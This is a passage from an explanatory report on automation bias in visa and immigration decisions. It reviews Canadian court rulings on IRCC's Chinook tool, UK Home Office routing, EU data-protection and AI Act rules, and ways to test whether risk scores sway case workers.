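Canada has produced much of the case law on refusal letters written with the help of software. Officers at its immigration department, IRCC, use a tool called Chinook, which displays applicants' details in a spreadsheet and offers ready-made reasons for refusal that officers can adapt. IRCC says Chinook uses no AI for decisions and doesn't recommend an outcome, as summarised in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026). It is therefore not a risk score, although it can display warnings called risk indicators.

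Canadian judges assess refusals under *Vavilov*, a 2019 Supreme Court ruling that requires an official's decision to be justified, transparent and intelligible in light of the evidence. They look mainly at the reasons the officer gave.

In *Safarian v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), the Federal Court quashed the refusal of a study permit to an Iranian engineer who wanted to study for a business degree. The officer's notes were mostly stock sentences that seemed to come from Chinook. The judge accepted stock sentences as long as the officer had visibly thought about the facts. The officer had discounted a letter promising the engineer a promotion because it didn't mention a pay rise, which the judge found illogical. At the hearing, the government's lawyer suggested a better reason for the refusal, but the judge wouldn't consider it because the officer hadn't written it down.

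Other applicants have won on similar grounds. In *Khosravi*, a woman explained that she needed her course to run a resort hotel on family land in northern Iran. The officer answered her study plan with what the Federal Court called three boilerplate sentences. In *Shaikh*, the court found that a stock phrase about the visit not being "consistent with a temporary stay" showed no engagement with the application.

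These applicants didn't have to prove anything about the software, because the reasons were inadequate whoever or whatever had produced them. Nadia's position is harder because her letter mentions real deposits in her bank account, so a judge could find it intelligible even if the case worker noticed the deposits only because of a wrong rating. The *Vavilov* standard is much better at catching officers who ignored the evidence than those who read it one-sidedly. If software starts to draft more specific refusals, applicants could find it harder to win even if the decisions are no better.

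Stock sentences are also weak evidence of automation bias, because an officer in a hurry can paste one into a file that has no rating. One lawyer cites internal figures suggesting that Canadian officers spend under two minutes on each temporary residence application.

Some lawyers partly blame automation for a surge in court cases. The Federal Court received about 6,400 immigration cases in 2020 and more than 28,000 in 2025, according to Global News' *Immigration lawyers say automation is partly driving a massive Federal Court backlog* (2026). IRCC denies that technology is the cause. These figures don't show the cause, because cases would also increase if refusals rose or applicants became more willing to sue.

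### Asking for the file

Nadia can next ask the Home Office for the personal data it holds about her, which British law generally entitles her to see. A rating attached to her application should count as personal data. The Home Office can withhold data if releasing it would be likely to harm immigration control, so she may receive a file with parts blacked out.

She can ask for her whole file without knowing that a score exists, but she has to recognise the score when the file arrives. The word "complex" on one page could easily look like an administrative note. A note that mentions the routing might mean very little, since staff told Neal's inspectors that the note they used was standard wording.

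Canadian applicants have similar trouble. In *Haghshenas v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), the Federal Court held that IRCC doesn't have to send the officer's notes with the refusal letter, so applicants have to ask for them. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, an immigration lawyer says that even then, the records contain no simple note of whether automated triage played a role, and that applicants have no formal way to challenge the triage category itself. Another lawyer had seen officers mention risk indicators only a handful of times in thousands of files, which may be because the indicators are rare or because officers rarely write about them.

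Applicants try to make up for missing information by comparing their cases with other people's. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compares IRCC's published assessment of its triage system with thousands of posts on Canadian immigration forums on Reddit. New Canadian Media reports that IRCC emphasised transparency and human oversight in the assessment, while applicants were using strangers' results to try to work out how much money they needed in the bank. They also wondered whether their nationality or the visa office had affected their case.

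The posts are good evidence of what applicants don't know, but not of how the triage works. People with delays and refusals probably post more than people whose visas arrived on time. Still, bad guesses can harm applicants. Someone who wrongly believes there is a minimum bank balance might borrow money to reach it, and a sudden deposit tends to make a case worker suspicious.

### Asking for the rules

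A copy of Nadia's own file wouldn't tell her how the software works. For that, she could make a freedom of information request. The ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) describes one such request. In October 2023 someone asked the Home Office about IPIC, the enforcement tool that recommends which immigration cases officials should act on. They asked which decisions it affected, what case workers saw when it made a recommendation, and how staff learned to use it. The Home Office released only parts of the documents. Just over a year after the request, the ICO ruled that it was entitled to withhold the rest.

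The Home Office argued that if the criteria IPIC uses to rank cases were published, people could make themselves look like a low priority and avoid enforcement. The person who made the request replied that knowing what a tool recommends isn't enough to change the recommendation, because people would also need to know how much each factor counted and have some control over those factors. The ICO sided with the Home Office, which had to show only that harm was likely, not certain.

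The two sides also disagreed about what IPIC does. The Home Office said it only suggests which case an official should take up next, and doesn't recommend whether to grant an application or bail. The requester thought the training materials pointed to wider use, but the ICO disagreed. Both accounts could be partly right, since software can prompt an official to review someone's bail conditions without recommending new ones. The Home Office also acknowledged that immigration staff do many things the requester hadn't listed, but said it only had to answer the question as asked. So an outsider must already know quite a lot about a tool to ask the right question about it.

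The argument that applicants would game the criteria if they knew them is strong for some criteria. Britain's 2020 routing rules favoured visitors whose trip would cost no more than a tenth of their annual income, and an applicant who knew this could understate the cost. But Nadia can't change her age, and people who return home on time to build a good travel record are doing what the authority wants.

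Fear of gaming is also a poor reason to hide that a tool exists or which decisions it affects. It is harder to say whether Nadia should learn her own rating after a refusal. One rating reveals little, but a visa agent with several hundred clients could compare their ratings and work out the rules. An authority could instead show the full rules to a judge or inspector in confidence. But outsiders can't point out mistaken or outdated rules they have never seen. Researchers had to sue to get the scoring rules for the RCA, the US detention tool.

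### What the court gets to see

Nadia could then apply for judicial review, in which a judge considers whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one. The Home Office would have a duty to be candid with the court about how it reached the decision, but it may not know whether the rating influenced her case worker.

Canadian judges have mostly been unwilling to examine the role of software in an officer's decision. In *Haghshenas*, an Iranian businessman who wanted to start a lift installation company in Canada argued that software had contributed to his refusal. The judge accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, though IRCC says its Chinook software doesn't use AI to make decisions. He held that this was irrelevant because an officer had made the decision, and that ruling otherwise "would elevate process over substance". In *Raja*, decided two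 months later, a similar argument failed because the applicant had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to overlook anything important, as Karas and Asadi explain. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* suggests that a 2025 ruling may point towards a requirement for "clear evidence" about the use of AI.

The Federal Court discusses this most fully in *Mehrara v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024). An officer using Chinook refused Fatemah Mehrara a permit to study management. Her lawyers filed 1,105 pages from a lawyer who researches these tools, and asked for the officer's working notes, any risk indicators and the Chinook spreadsheet. IRCC couldn't produce that material because each day it deletes everything Chinook generates.

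The judge ruled that the court didn't need it. Mehrara's main complaint was that the officer's reasons didn't fit her evidence, and the judge could decide that by reading both. He agreed with her and quashed the refusal. He also held that an officer's passing thoughts are barely relevant to judicial review, if at all, because a court reviews the reasons the officer finally gave.

Risk indicators received more attention. Evidence in the case described a separate tool that searches new applications for patterns linked to past fraud, crime or other problems. Specialist officers review the matches, decide whether to investigate, and pass the results to the officer handling the application. The judge accepted that bias could enter this way, although the evidence described checks to prevent it. But Mehrara's file showed no risk indicator, and the officer testified that she didn't know what the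 indicators were.

On those facts the ruling seems right, because the deleted material could hardly have shown the influence of a warning that didn't exist. But an applicant who did have a warning would have to link the tool to a particular mistake after the department had deleted material that might help to show the link. The judge seems to have recognised this. He warned that the outcome might be different where risk indicators were present, and that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice".

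Better records would still show only what appeared on the screen, not how the officer interpreted it. The usual remedy, which the judge ordered in both *Safarian* and *Mehrara*, is to send the application back to a different officer. But if a wrong rating stays attached to a file, the new officer may see it too.

### How judges could deal with automation bias

British law already has rules that could apply to a case worker who relies too much on software. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, identify several, while noting that the courts had not yet used them for this purpose. In Nadia's case they might work as follows:

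- A case worker must take relevant matters into account. If they relied on the rating and ignored her teaching job, they may have broken this rule, although its scope is limited.
- They must not rely on irrelevant matters. A case worker who treats "complex", a label meant for distributing work, as evidence that she is dishonest is using it for something it wasn't designed to support.
- They must not "fetter their discretion", which means following a rule or prompt without considering the individual case.
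- They must make reasonable inquiries. A case worker who never compared the full phone numbers may not have done enough to learn the facts.

Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) argue in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* that officials who blindly follow an outside company's software may have unlawfully delegated their decision to the developer. They looked at immigration and three other areas of government in six countries, including Canada, Germany and the United States, and found that automation bias had not become a major issue of procedural fairness in any of them. But they expected more lawsuits about government algorithms.

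Kazim and Tomlinson distinguish between simple and complex cases. In a simple case, the case worker overlooked something important. Nadia can often point to the gap in the reasons, and a judge can quash the refusal without asking whether software caused it. The Canadian applicants who beat stock sentences won in roughly this way. In a complex case, the applicant has to prove automation bias itself, for example by showing that an office refuses everyone its software rates as high risk. The judge would then need detailed data on decisions and ratings, which the government may not have collected and may not publish.

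This distinction is useful, but their example of a complex case is less conclusive than it looks, because an office with very accurate software could show the same pattern. The court would also need error rates with and without the score, which no refused visitor could realistically provide.

Even perfect data about the office might not show whether the score caused Nadia's refusal. In the invented experiment earlier, case workers got 20% of files wrong without a score and 35% wrong with an incorrect one. Suppose all these errors are wrongful refusals and the score never prevents one. Out of 100 people with an incorrect score, the office refuses 35, including 20 it would have refused without the score. The score therefore caused 15 of the 35 refusals, so the chance that it caused any particular one is about 43%. Because this is below 50%, a judge could be certain that the office had a problem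 with automation bias and still be unable to say that it probably caused Nadia's refusal.

She might not need to prove that much. A British court can quash a decision that an official reached unlawfully, and the law requires it to refuse a remedy only where it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same. But she would still have to show, from the refusal letter and the file, that her own case worker relied on the rating unlawfully.

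### What changes when a human decides

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based *solely* on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, explains that people affected by such decisions are also entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. An authority can argue that neither protection applies if a case worker makes the final decision. The applicant may therefore have a weaker right to an explanation of the software, even if the case worker relied on it heavily.

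Britain's information regulator, the ICO, agreed that the Home Office's IPIC was not an automated decision-making tool, since staff review its recommendations and the Home Office encourages them to reject unsuitable ones. The Home Office also said it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. But the ICO was ruling on a request for documents, and its published decision includes no figures on how often staff reject a recommendation.

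The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made the human-involvement defence harder to use in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. The case began when a bank refused a woman a loan. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in general terms. It wouldn't reveal the factors or their weights, which it considered a trade secret, according to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*.

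SCHUFA only calculated a score, and the bank made the lending decision. But the court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the judges reasoned that if only the bank's final step counted as a decision, companies could get around Article 22 and customers would lose its protection.

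Immigration lawyers could use the same reasoning against a risk score, but with two difficulties. The ruling dealt with a score that one company passed to another, while an immigration authority often produces its own, so the gap in protection may be smaller. The "almost all cases" standard is also hard to meet. Croydon's case workers refused only about half of the visit applications rated red, so the ratings could have changed hundreds of decisions and still fallen well short of it. A court can apply the test, but it depends on how often people and software agree, which is a poor measure of influence.

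A later ruling, C-203/22, strengthened the right to an explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the check had used her data to reach its result. Giving her a complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. If the company wanted to protect trade secrets, it had to show them to a regulator or judge, who would weigh its interest in secrecy against her right to an explanation.

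This kind of explanation could help Nadia a lot. If she learned that she would have been rated "non-complex" without the phone match, she could show that the match was false. She still wouldn't learn what the case worker thought of it. British courts may take the EU rulings of 2023 and 2025 into account but don't have to follow them.

Britain has since rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act relaxes the general restriction on automated decisions but keeps safeguards, such as the right to ask for human intervention.

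A case worker who clicks "refuse" without opening the file should fail the test of "meaningful" involvement, but one who spends 18 minutes on Nadia's papers and distrusts them all because of a red label would probably pass. The test is mainly whether a person took a real part in the decision, and people with automation bias often do.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cover AI that helps officials examine asylum, visa and residence applications or assess the risk of irregular migration. Developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. In July 2026 the EU postponed this duty for migration systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027.

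Awareness is a modest aim, because people can know about automation bias and still be subject to it. The Act may also not cover simpler tools, because its definition of AI isn't meant to include software that only applies rules written by people. If the Act applied in Britain, the Home Office could probably argue that it doesn't cover the department's visa routing.

The Act also gives people a right, with exceptions, to an explanation of the role that a high-risk system played in a decision about them. This comes closer than the other rules to addressing how the score influenced the case worker. But an authority will probably describe the system's official role, such as sending certain files to senior staff. It can't describe an effect on the case worker that nobody has measured. Authorities also have to register high-risk migration systems, but in a part of the EU's database that the public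 can't see, so applicants can't use the register to find out that a tool exists.

### People are opaque too

Case workers were refusing people for unstated reasons long before they had software. If Nadia's case worker distrusts her because of her surname, that won't appear in the letter either, and no request for data will uncover it. The Canadian judges therefore have some reason to treat an officer's private hunch and a warning on a screen in much the same way, and to ask only whether the stated reasons justify the refusal.

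Software can even make bad decisions easier to find. Researchers were able to recalculate Allegheny's faulty risk scores, which would be impossible with a hunch. The comparison of green and red refusals in Croydon was possible only because the office had recorded the colours. A wrong rule in a tool can affect every applicant who matches it, in every office, so finding it can help far more people than correcting one prejudiced case worker.

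This is a good argument against assuming that applicants were better off before, but it applies only where the authority keeps the scores and lets someone independent examine them. Canada loses some of that advantage by deleting Chinook material daily. Even where the records survive, they mostly help researchers and inspectors who can compare thousands of files, rather than Nadia, who has only her own.

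## Safeguards and how to test whether they work

Nadia can do little about a score's influence on her own application, so her protection depends mostly on how the office works. Immigration authorities can use several safeguards, but each blocks only some of the mechanisms behind automation bias.

### Hiding the score

A case worker who never sees a rating can't anchon on it, search the file for evidence that fits it, or count a bank statement twice. But the rating is hard to hide, because case workers at the Home Office can infer the routing from the files they receive. To hide it properly, an office would have to mix simple and complex files and allow the same time for each, which would lose much of the time the tool saves.

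Managers' more basic objection is that case workers will make worse decisions if they don't know about a known risk. Whether they are right depends on what the rating adds. In the earlier example, 80 of the 260 applicants with weak finances are not genuine visitors. Suppose case workers would grant all 260 visas if they saw no ratings, but refuse everyone rated red if they did.

| What the red rating adds | Mistakes with the rating hidden | Mistakes with the rating shown |
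|---|---|---|
| New information from border records | 80 wrongful grants | 32 wrongful grants and 36 wrongful refusals |
| Nothing beyond the bank statement | 80 wrongful grants | 180 wrongful refusals |

Hiding the rating raises the number of mistakes from 68 to 80 if the rating adds new information, but lowers it from 180 to 80 if the rating only repeats the bank statement. A manager who wants case workers to see the rating should therefore be able to say what it adds to the file.

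An office could also show case workers the fact behind a risk rating instead of the colour-coded rating itself. A case worker can check a statement such as "overstayed by 40 days in 2019", and the applicant can respond to it, but neither is possible with "high risk". This won't work for a rating based only on how similar applicants behaved, because there is no fact about the applicant to show.

Managers also defend the sorting itself. Neal found that Britain's routing appeared to identify complex applications accurately, which helps them reach staff with the right skills. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) similarly argues that Canada's triage leaves officers more time to assess applications. An office can get these benefits by sending files to suitable staff without showing them a label.

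### Deciding before seeing the score

Case workers could instead record a provisional decision, then see the score and decide again. They would first read the file without being anchored by the score, and still get whatever information the score contains. Researchers often use this sequence because the change between the two answers measures the advice's influence. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants made a prediction and rated their confidence, saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and then made a new prediction and rated their confidence again.

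The evidence that this order improves decisions is mixed. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, by Ben Green, a critic of such policies, cites experiments in which asking people for a preliminary decision helped them work with an algorithm. But the aircraft task used the same order, and wrong advice still made members of the public abandon roughly a third of their correct answers. A case worker who decides first can read the file without being influenced by the score, but may still defer to it afterwards.

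*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) found a similar weakness in a medical experiment that compared participants' treatment choices without and with AI advice. Participants moved towards the treatments that the AI mentioned, and the size of the shift did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. When the advice was poor, choosing a treatment close to the AI's but not the same helped to preserve the quality of their decisions. A visa decision has fewer intermediate options, though a case worker in doubt can ask for another document.

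The main practical benefit may be a record of the case worker's first answer. If a case worker first wrote "grant" and then refused Nadia after seeing the red score, a manager could find that file and ask what else had changed. An ordinary record would show only the red score and the refusal. A hurried case worker might enter a token first answer, so the office would need to allow time for it.

### Reasons, random reviews and test files

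Requiring written reasons for every decision, not only for overrides, would stop agreement with the score from being the easy option. Green includes written justifications and supervisor approval for overrides among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate, and there is even less evidence on requiring reasons for agreement.

Officials who must explain why they followed a recommendation may resort to boilerplate, like Croydon's template notes and the stock sentences in Canadian refusals. Explanations also take time. An official who handles 60 recommendations a day and spends five minutes explaining each one would need five hours. A single line naming one fact from the file, other than the rating, might take 30 seconds, or half an hour a day. An office could also stop requiring reasons for overrides, which would remove the asymmetry without adding work, but it would then learn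 less about why its staff disagree with the tool.

Random reviews of decisions that agree with the score would catch errors that reviews of overrides miss. If reviewers found eight mistakes in a 1% sample of Croydon's agreeing decisions (about 164 files), the estimated error rate would be about 5%, and the true rate would probably be between 2.5% and 9%. That estimate is precise enough to reveal a serious problem, but it would not show how many of the mistakes the score had caused, because case workers also make mistakes without one.

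Reviewers should judge the file before they see the rating or the decision, or they may repeat the original error. Canada's immigration department monitors whether officers make the same positive eligibility decisions as the software, according to a copy of its impact assessment, IRCC (2023). If these officers can see that the software has already approved the applicant, their agreement is weak evidence that the approval was correct.

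A second review within the same department is not a reliable safeguard either. Britain replaced many immigration appeals with administrative review, in which Home Office staff reconsider a decision at the applicant's request. Ten years later the system was "a long way from working in the way that was intended", according to the chief inspector's *An inspection of administrative reviews April – August 2025*.

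Test files, which are invented applications with wrong ratings, come closest to measuring automation bias in a working office. Managers would slip them into the queue, much as airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. Other case workers would need to judge the same files without a rating, so that the office could subtract the mistakes people make anyway. The results would be rough at first. If case workers misjudged 21 of 60 test files (35%), the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points.

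An office can test whether staff notice false risk ratings by giving them invented files. Staff might recognise these files, or become overcautious if managers used the results to discipline them. But the office could not run the test on real applicants, because it would be knowingly exposing them to a false rating.

### Training and explanations

Training should make case workers check more and trust the software less blindly. IRCC trains its officers not to let triage results influence them, and its user manual describes the triage categories as administrative groupings that give no guidance on risk. The department counts both as protection against automation bias. They may help, but in the research Green reviews, the bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify. Teaching case workers about a specific fault, such as a phone match that compares only nine digits,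 would probably help more than a general warning because they would know what to check.

Green reports that explanations have not helped people use predictions better, and that in some experiments they increased trust in wrong recommendations, even though showing which facts went into a score ought to prevent double counting.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested a more unusual explanation, a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. In the experiment, 48 Americans with no expertise decided whether to grant or deny parole. Each judged 8 candidates alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and the chart, in varying order. The researchers generated the charts at random and balanced the recommendations so that they carried no useful information.

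The chart made no clear difference to automation bias. Participants agreed with the AI in 58.9% of cases without the chart and 56.6% with it (p = 0.305). Useless yes-or-no advice would match people's decisions about half the time, so there was little deference for the chart to reduce. Accuracy was around 60% in all three conditions, and participants' usability ratings of the system fell from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100 with the chart.

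The paper's main claim is that the chart made decisions fairer. The average gap in accuracy between black and white candidates was 26.6 percentage points when participants decided alone, 16.7 with the AI and 11.1 with the chart. But the researchers measured the size of each participant's gap and ignored its direction, so differences due to chance count as unfairness, and these are larger when there are fewer cases. The three conditions had 4, 8 and 16 candidates from each group, respectively. With those numbers, an unbiased participant who judges 60% of cases correctly would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points, which are as large as the gaps the researchers found.

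Before the experiment, Daish and colleagues ran a simulation and concluded that the different numbers of cases in each condition would not distort their results. The calculation above suggests that they would. Repeating the experiment with equal numbers would settle the question. Until then, the experiment is very weak evidence that the chart improves fairness.

### Showing uncertainty

A colour rating does not show how uncertain the risk score is. If the screen also showed a range, or a warning that the score was close to a threshold, case workers might rely less on uncertain scores.

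*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested a cue of this kind in an experiment where participants judged listings with an AI's help. Some saw only the AI's combined advice, while others also saw two separate assessments based on different evidence, so that a disagreement between them could serve as a warning. Those who saw the separate assessments were more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. They followed correct advice in 74.7% of cases, compared with 69.8% in the other group, and corrected wrong advice in 35.8%, compared with 41.9%. Perhaps the extra detail made the advice look more thorough.

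*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) studied a different kind of uncertainty, which arises when two models are about equally accurate overall but disagree about a particular person. The researchers built two such models for a selective American university, using the same method but slightly different years of past applications. Each model rated applicants from 1 to 10 on their chance of admission. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2022 admissions cycle, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw.

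The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, or 73%. Among these, the admission rate was 0.42 percentage points higher when the higher score was shown instead of the lower one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Larger gaps between the scores had no consistent effect either.

This is encouraging because it suggests that officers did not mechanically follow a model's quirks. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, and the 95% interval extends up to roughly one percentage point, so the experiment doesn't rule out that the higher score improved an applicant's chances by about a quarter. Every officer also saw a score, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have decided without one. The university also described the score as a rough guide to where officers should direct their attention, whereas a red visa rating is a warning.

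Officers in the experiment saw a single number and never learned that another model disagreed, so the experiment didn't test whether showing uncertainty helps, despite its title. An immigration authority could build two models and tell case workers when the models disagree. Given the listings experiment, the authority should test that display before relying on it.

### Green's objection to human oversight

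Green argues that policies requiring human oversight can make matters worse by legitimising flawed tools. He reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by software, 14 stressed human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. All of them rely on people being able to catch a tool's mistakes, but he argues that most of the evidence suggests they can't.

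If he is right, the human check gives politicians and the public a false sense of security, and an agency can adopt a tool that nobody would accept without that check. It also shifts blame to the staff who use the tool. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, although the chief had acknowledged that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics objected.

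Green also finds a contradiction in a Wisconsin ruling, *State v. Loomis*. The court accepted the use of a risk score in sentencing partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it, but a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. An immigration authority contradicts itself in the same way if it praises the information its tool provides and also insists that the tool never influences a decision.

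In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) agree with Green. They compare vague talk of a "human in the loop" to greenwashing and cite a review of over a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses in decision tasks. This benchmark is demanding, because a case worker with a score could do worse than the software alone and still decide better than a case worker without it.

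Officials may defer to software less in practice than Green fears. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, concludes that AI tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing so far. This is evidence against the worry that people copy the software, but it doesn't show that they correct its errors, since an official who ignores a tool isn't checking it. Lee and colleagues warn that their own result doesn't show that admissions officers were exercising oversight.

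Another reply is that oversight can work under the right conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) looks for these in the technology, the person and the workplace. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on a stricter account, in which an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the system, self-control and suitable intentions. Britain's junior visa staff would struggle to meet these requirements, because they can't refuse an application and their daily targets give them a reason not to look closely. Even on this view, Green's point partly holds, because an authority would have to show that its own staff meet the conditions.

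Green would keep people involved in decisions, but he wants agencies to justify a tool before they use it, with experiments showing that staff can oversee it. They would then seek public or democratic approval and keep monitoring the results. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, but delay can hurt people if the tool is good, as the Colorado child protection tool seems to have been. Laboratory experiments also leave out the queues and blame that staff face at work, so an authority would need to test the tool in a real office as well.

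### A trial on red visa files

An authority whose case workers see a colour rating could test the rating's influence by hiding it on a random half of all files. If it were hidden only on red files, case workers would know that a blank meant red. Family members who apply together should be in the same group. Both groups need the same staff, the same time per file and the same rules about managers' approval. Specific warnings, such as a confirmed match to a stolen passport, should stay visible in both.

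The main result would be the refusal rate on red files with and without the colour. Croydon refused about half of its red visit applications, so suppose that hiding the colour would reduce refusals from 50% to 45%. The number of files the trial needs is:

files per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ (0.50 − 0.45)² ≈ 1,560

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The two groups together need about 3,120 red files. Croydon handled 6,421 in January and February 2017, so one month would have been enough.

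The same month would also have been long enough to test whether green ratings make case workers miss problems. Detecting a rise in refusals from 3.6% to 5% when the colour is hidden would take about 3,300 green files per group, and Croydon handled nearly 6,800 green files a month. Smaller effects on red files would take longer to detect. A fall in refusals from 50% to 48% would require about 9,800 red files per group, or roughly six months of work.

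Courts have already run trials like this. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a trial in Utah in which judges made their first bail decision from paper files, with no hearing. The researchers randomly gave or withheld a risk score in 9,855 cases. Judges released 18.3% of defendants without cash bail when they had no score and 23.6% when they had one. Almost all of the increase came in cases where the tool recommended release. The score made these judges more lenient, which shows that people who decide on paper, as visa staff mostly do, can respond to a score.

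### Whether the decisions got worse

If case workers refused 50% of red files when they could see the colour and 45% when they could not, the trial would show that the colour influenced them, but not that the extra refusals were wrong. The colour could have made them read those files more carefully and notice that the applications were weak.

To find out whether seeing the colour rating makes officials' decisions worse, the authority would need experienced officials or immigration judges to review a random sample of cases from both groups, those decided with the colour visible and those decided with it hidden. The reviewers should see the application but not the colour, the decision or the group. If they disagreed with more of the decisions in the group with visible colours, the rating would have made decisions worse by their standard. This review would be the most time-consuming part of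 the test. To detect a rise in mistakes from 20% to 25%, they would have to review about 1,090 files per group. At 20 minutes a file, that would take five reviewers about a month.

The authority could also follow up the people it admitted. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show how randomisation gets round part of the selective labels problem. Two random groups of the same size should contain about the same number of people who would comply with their visas. If fewer compliant visitors arrive from one group, case workers must have refused more of them:

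extra refusals of compliant people = compliant visitors admitted with the rating hidden − compliant visitors admitted with it shown

Suppose the office approves 858 of 1,560 visa applications with the colour hidden, and 43 of those visitors overstay while 815 comply. With the colour shown, it approves 780 of 1,560, and 35 overstay while 745 comply. Showing the colour therefore leads to 78 more refusals, which prevent eight overstays and keep out 70 people who would have left on time, although nobody observed what any refused applicant would have done.

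Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this reasoning to the bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Seeing the score increased the judge's agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points but did not change the judge's error rate. Measuring only agreement would have shown that the score influenced the judge, but not whether it made decisions better or worse overall.

For visas, this method needs reliable exit records and months of waiting, and small differences in overstaying could be due to chance. It also uses a different standard from the law. Nadia might be certain to go home and still send too little evidence to prove it, so a refusal could be lawful. Only the reviewers who read her file could judge whether it was.
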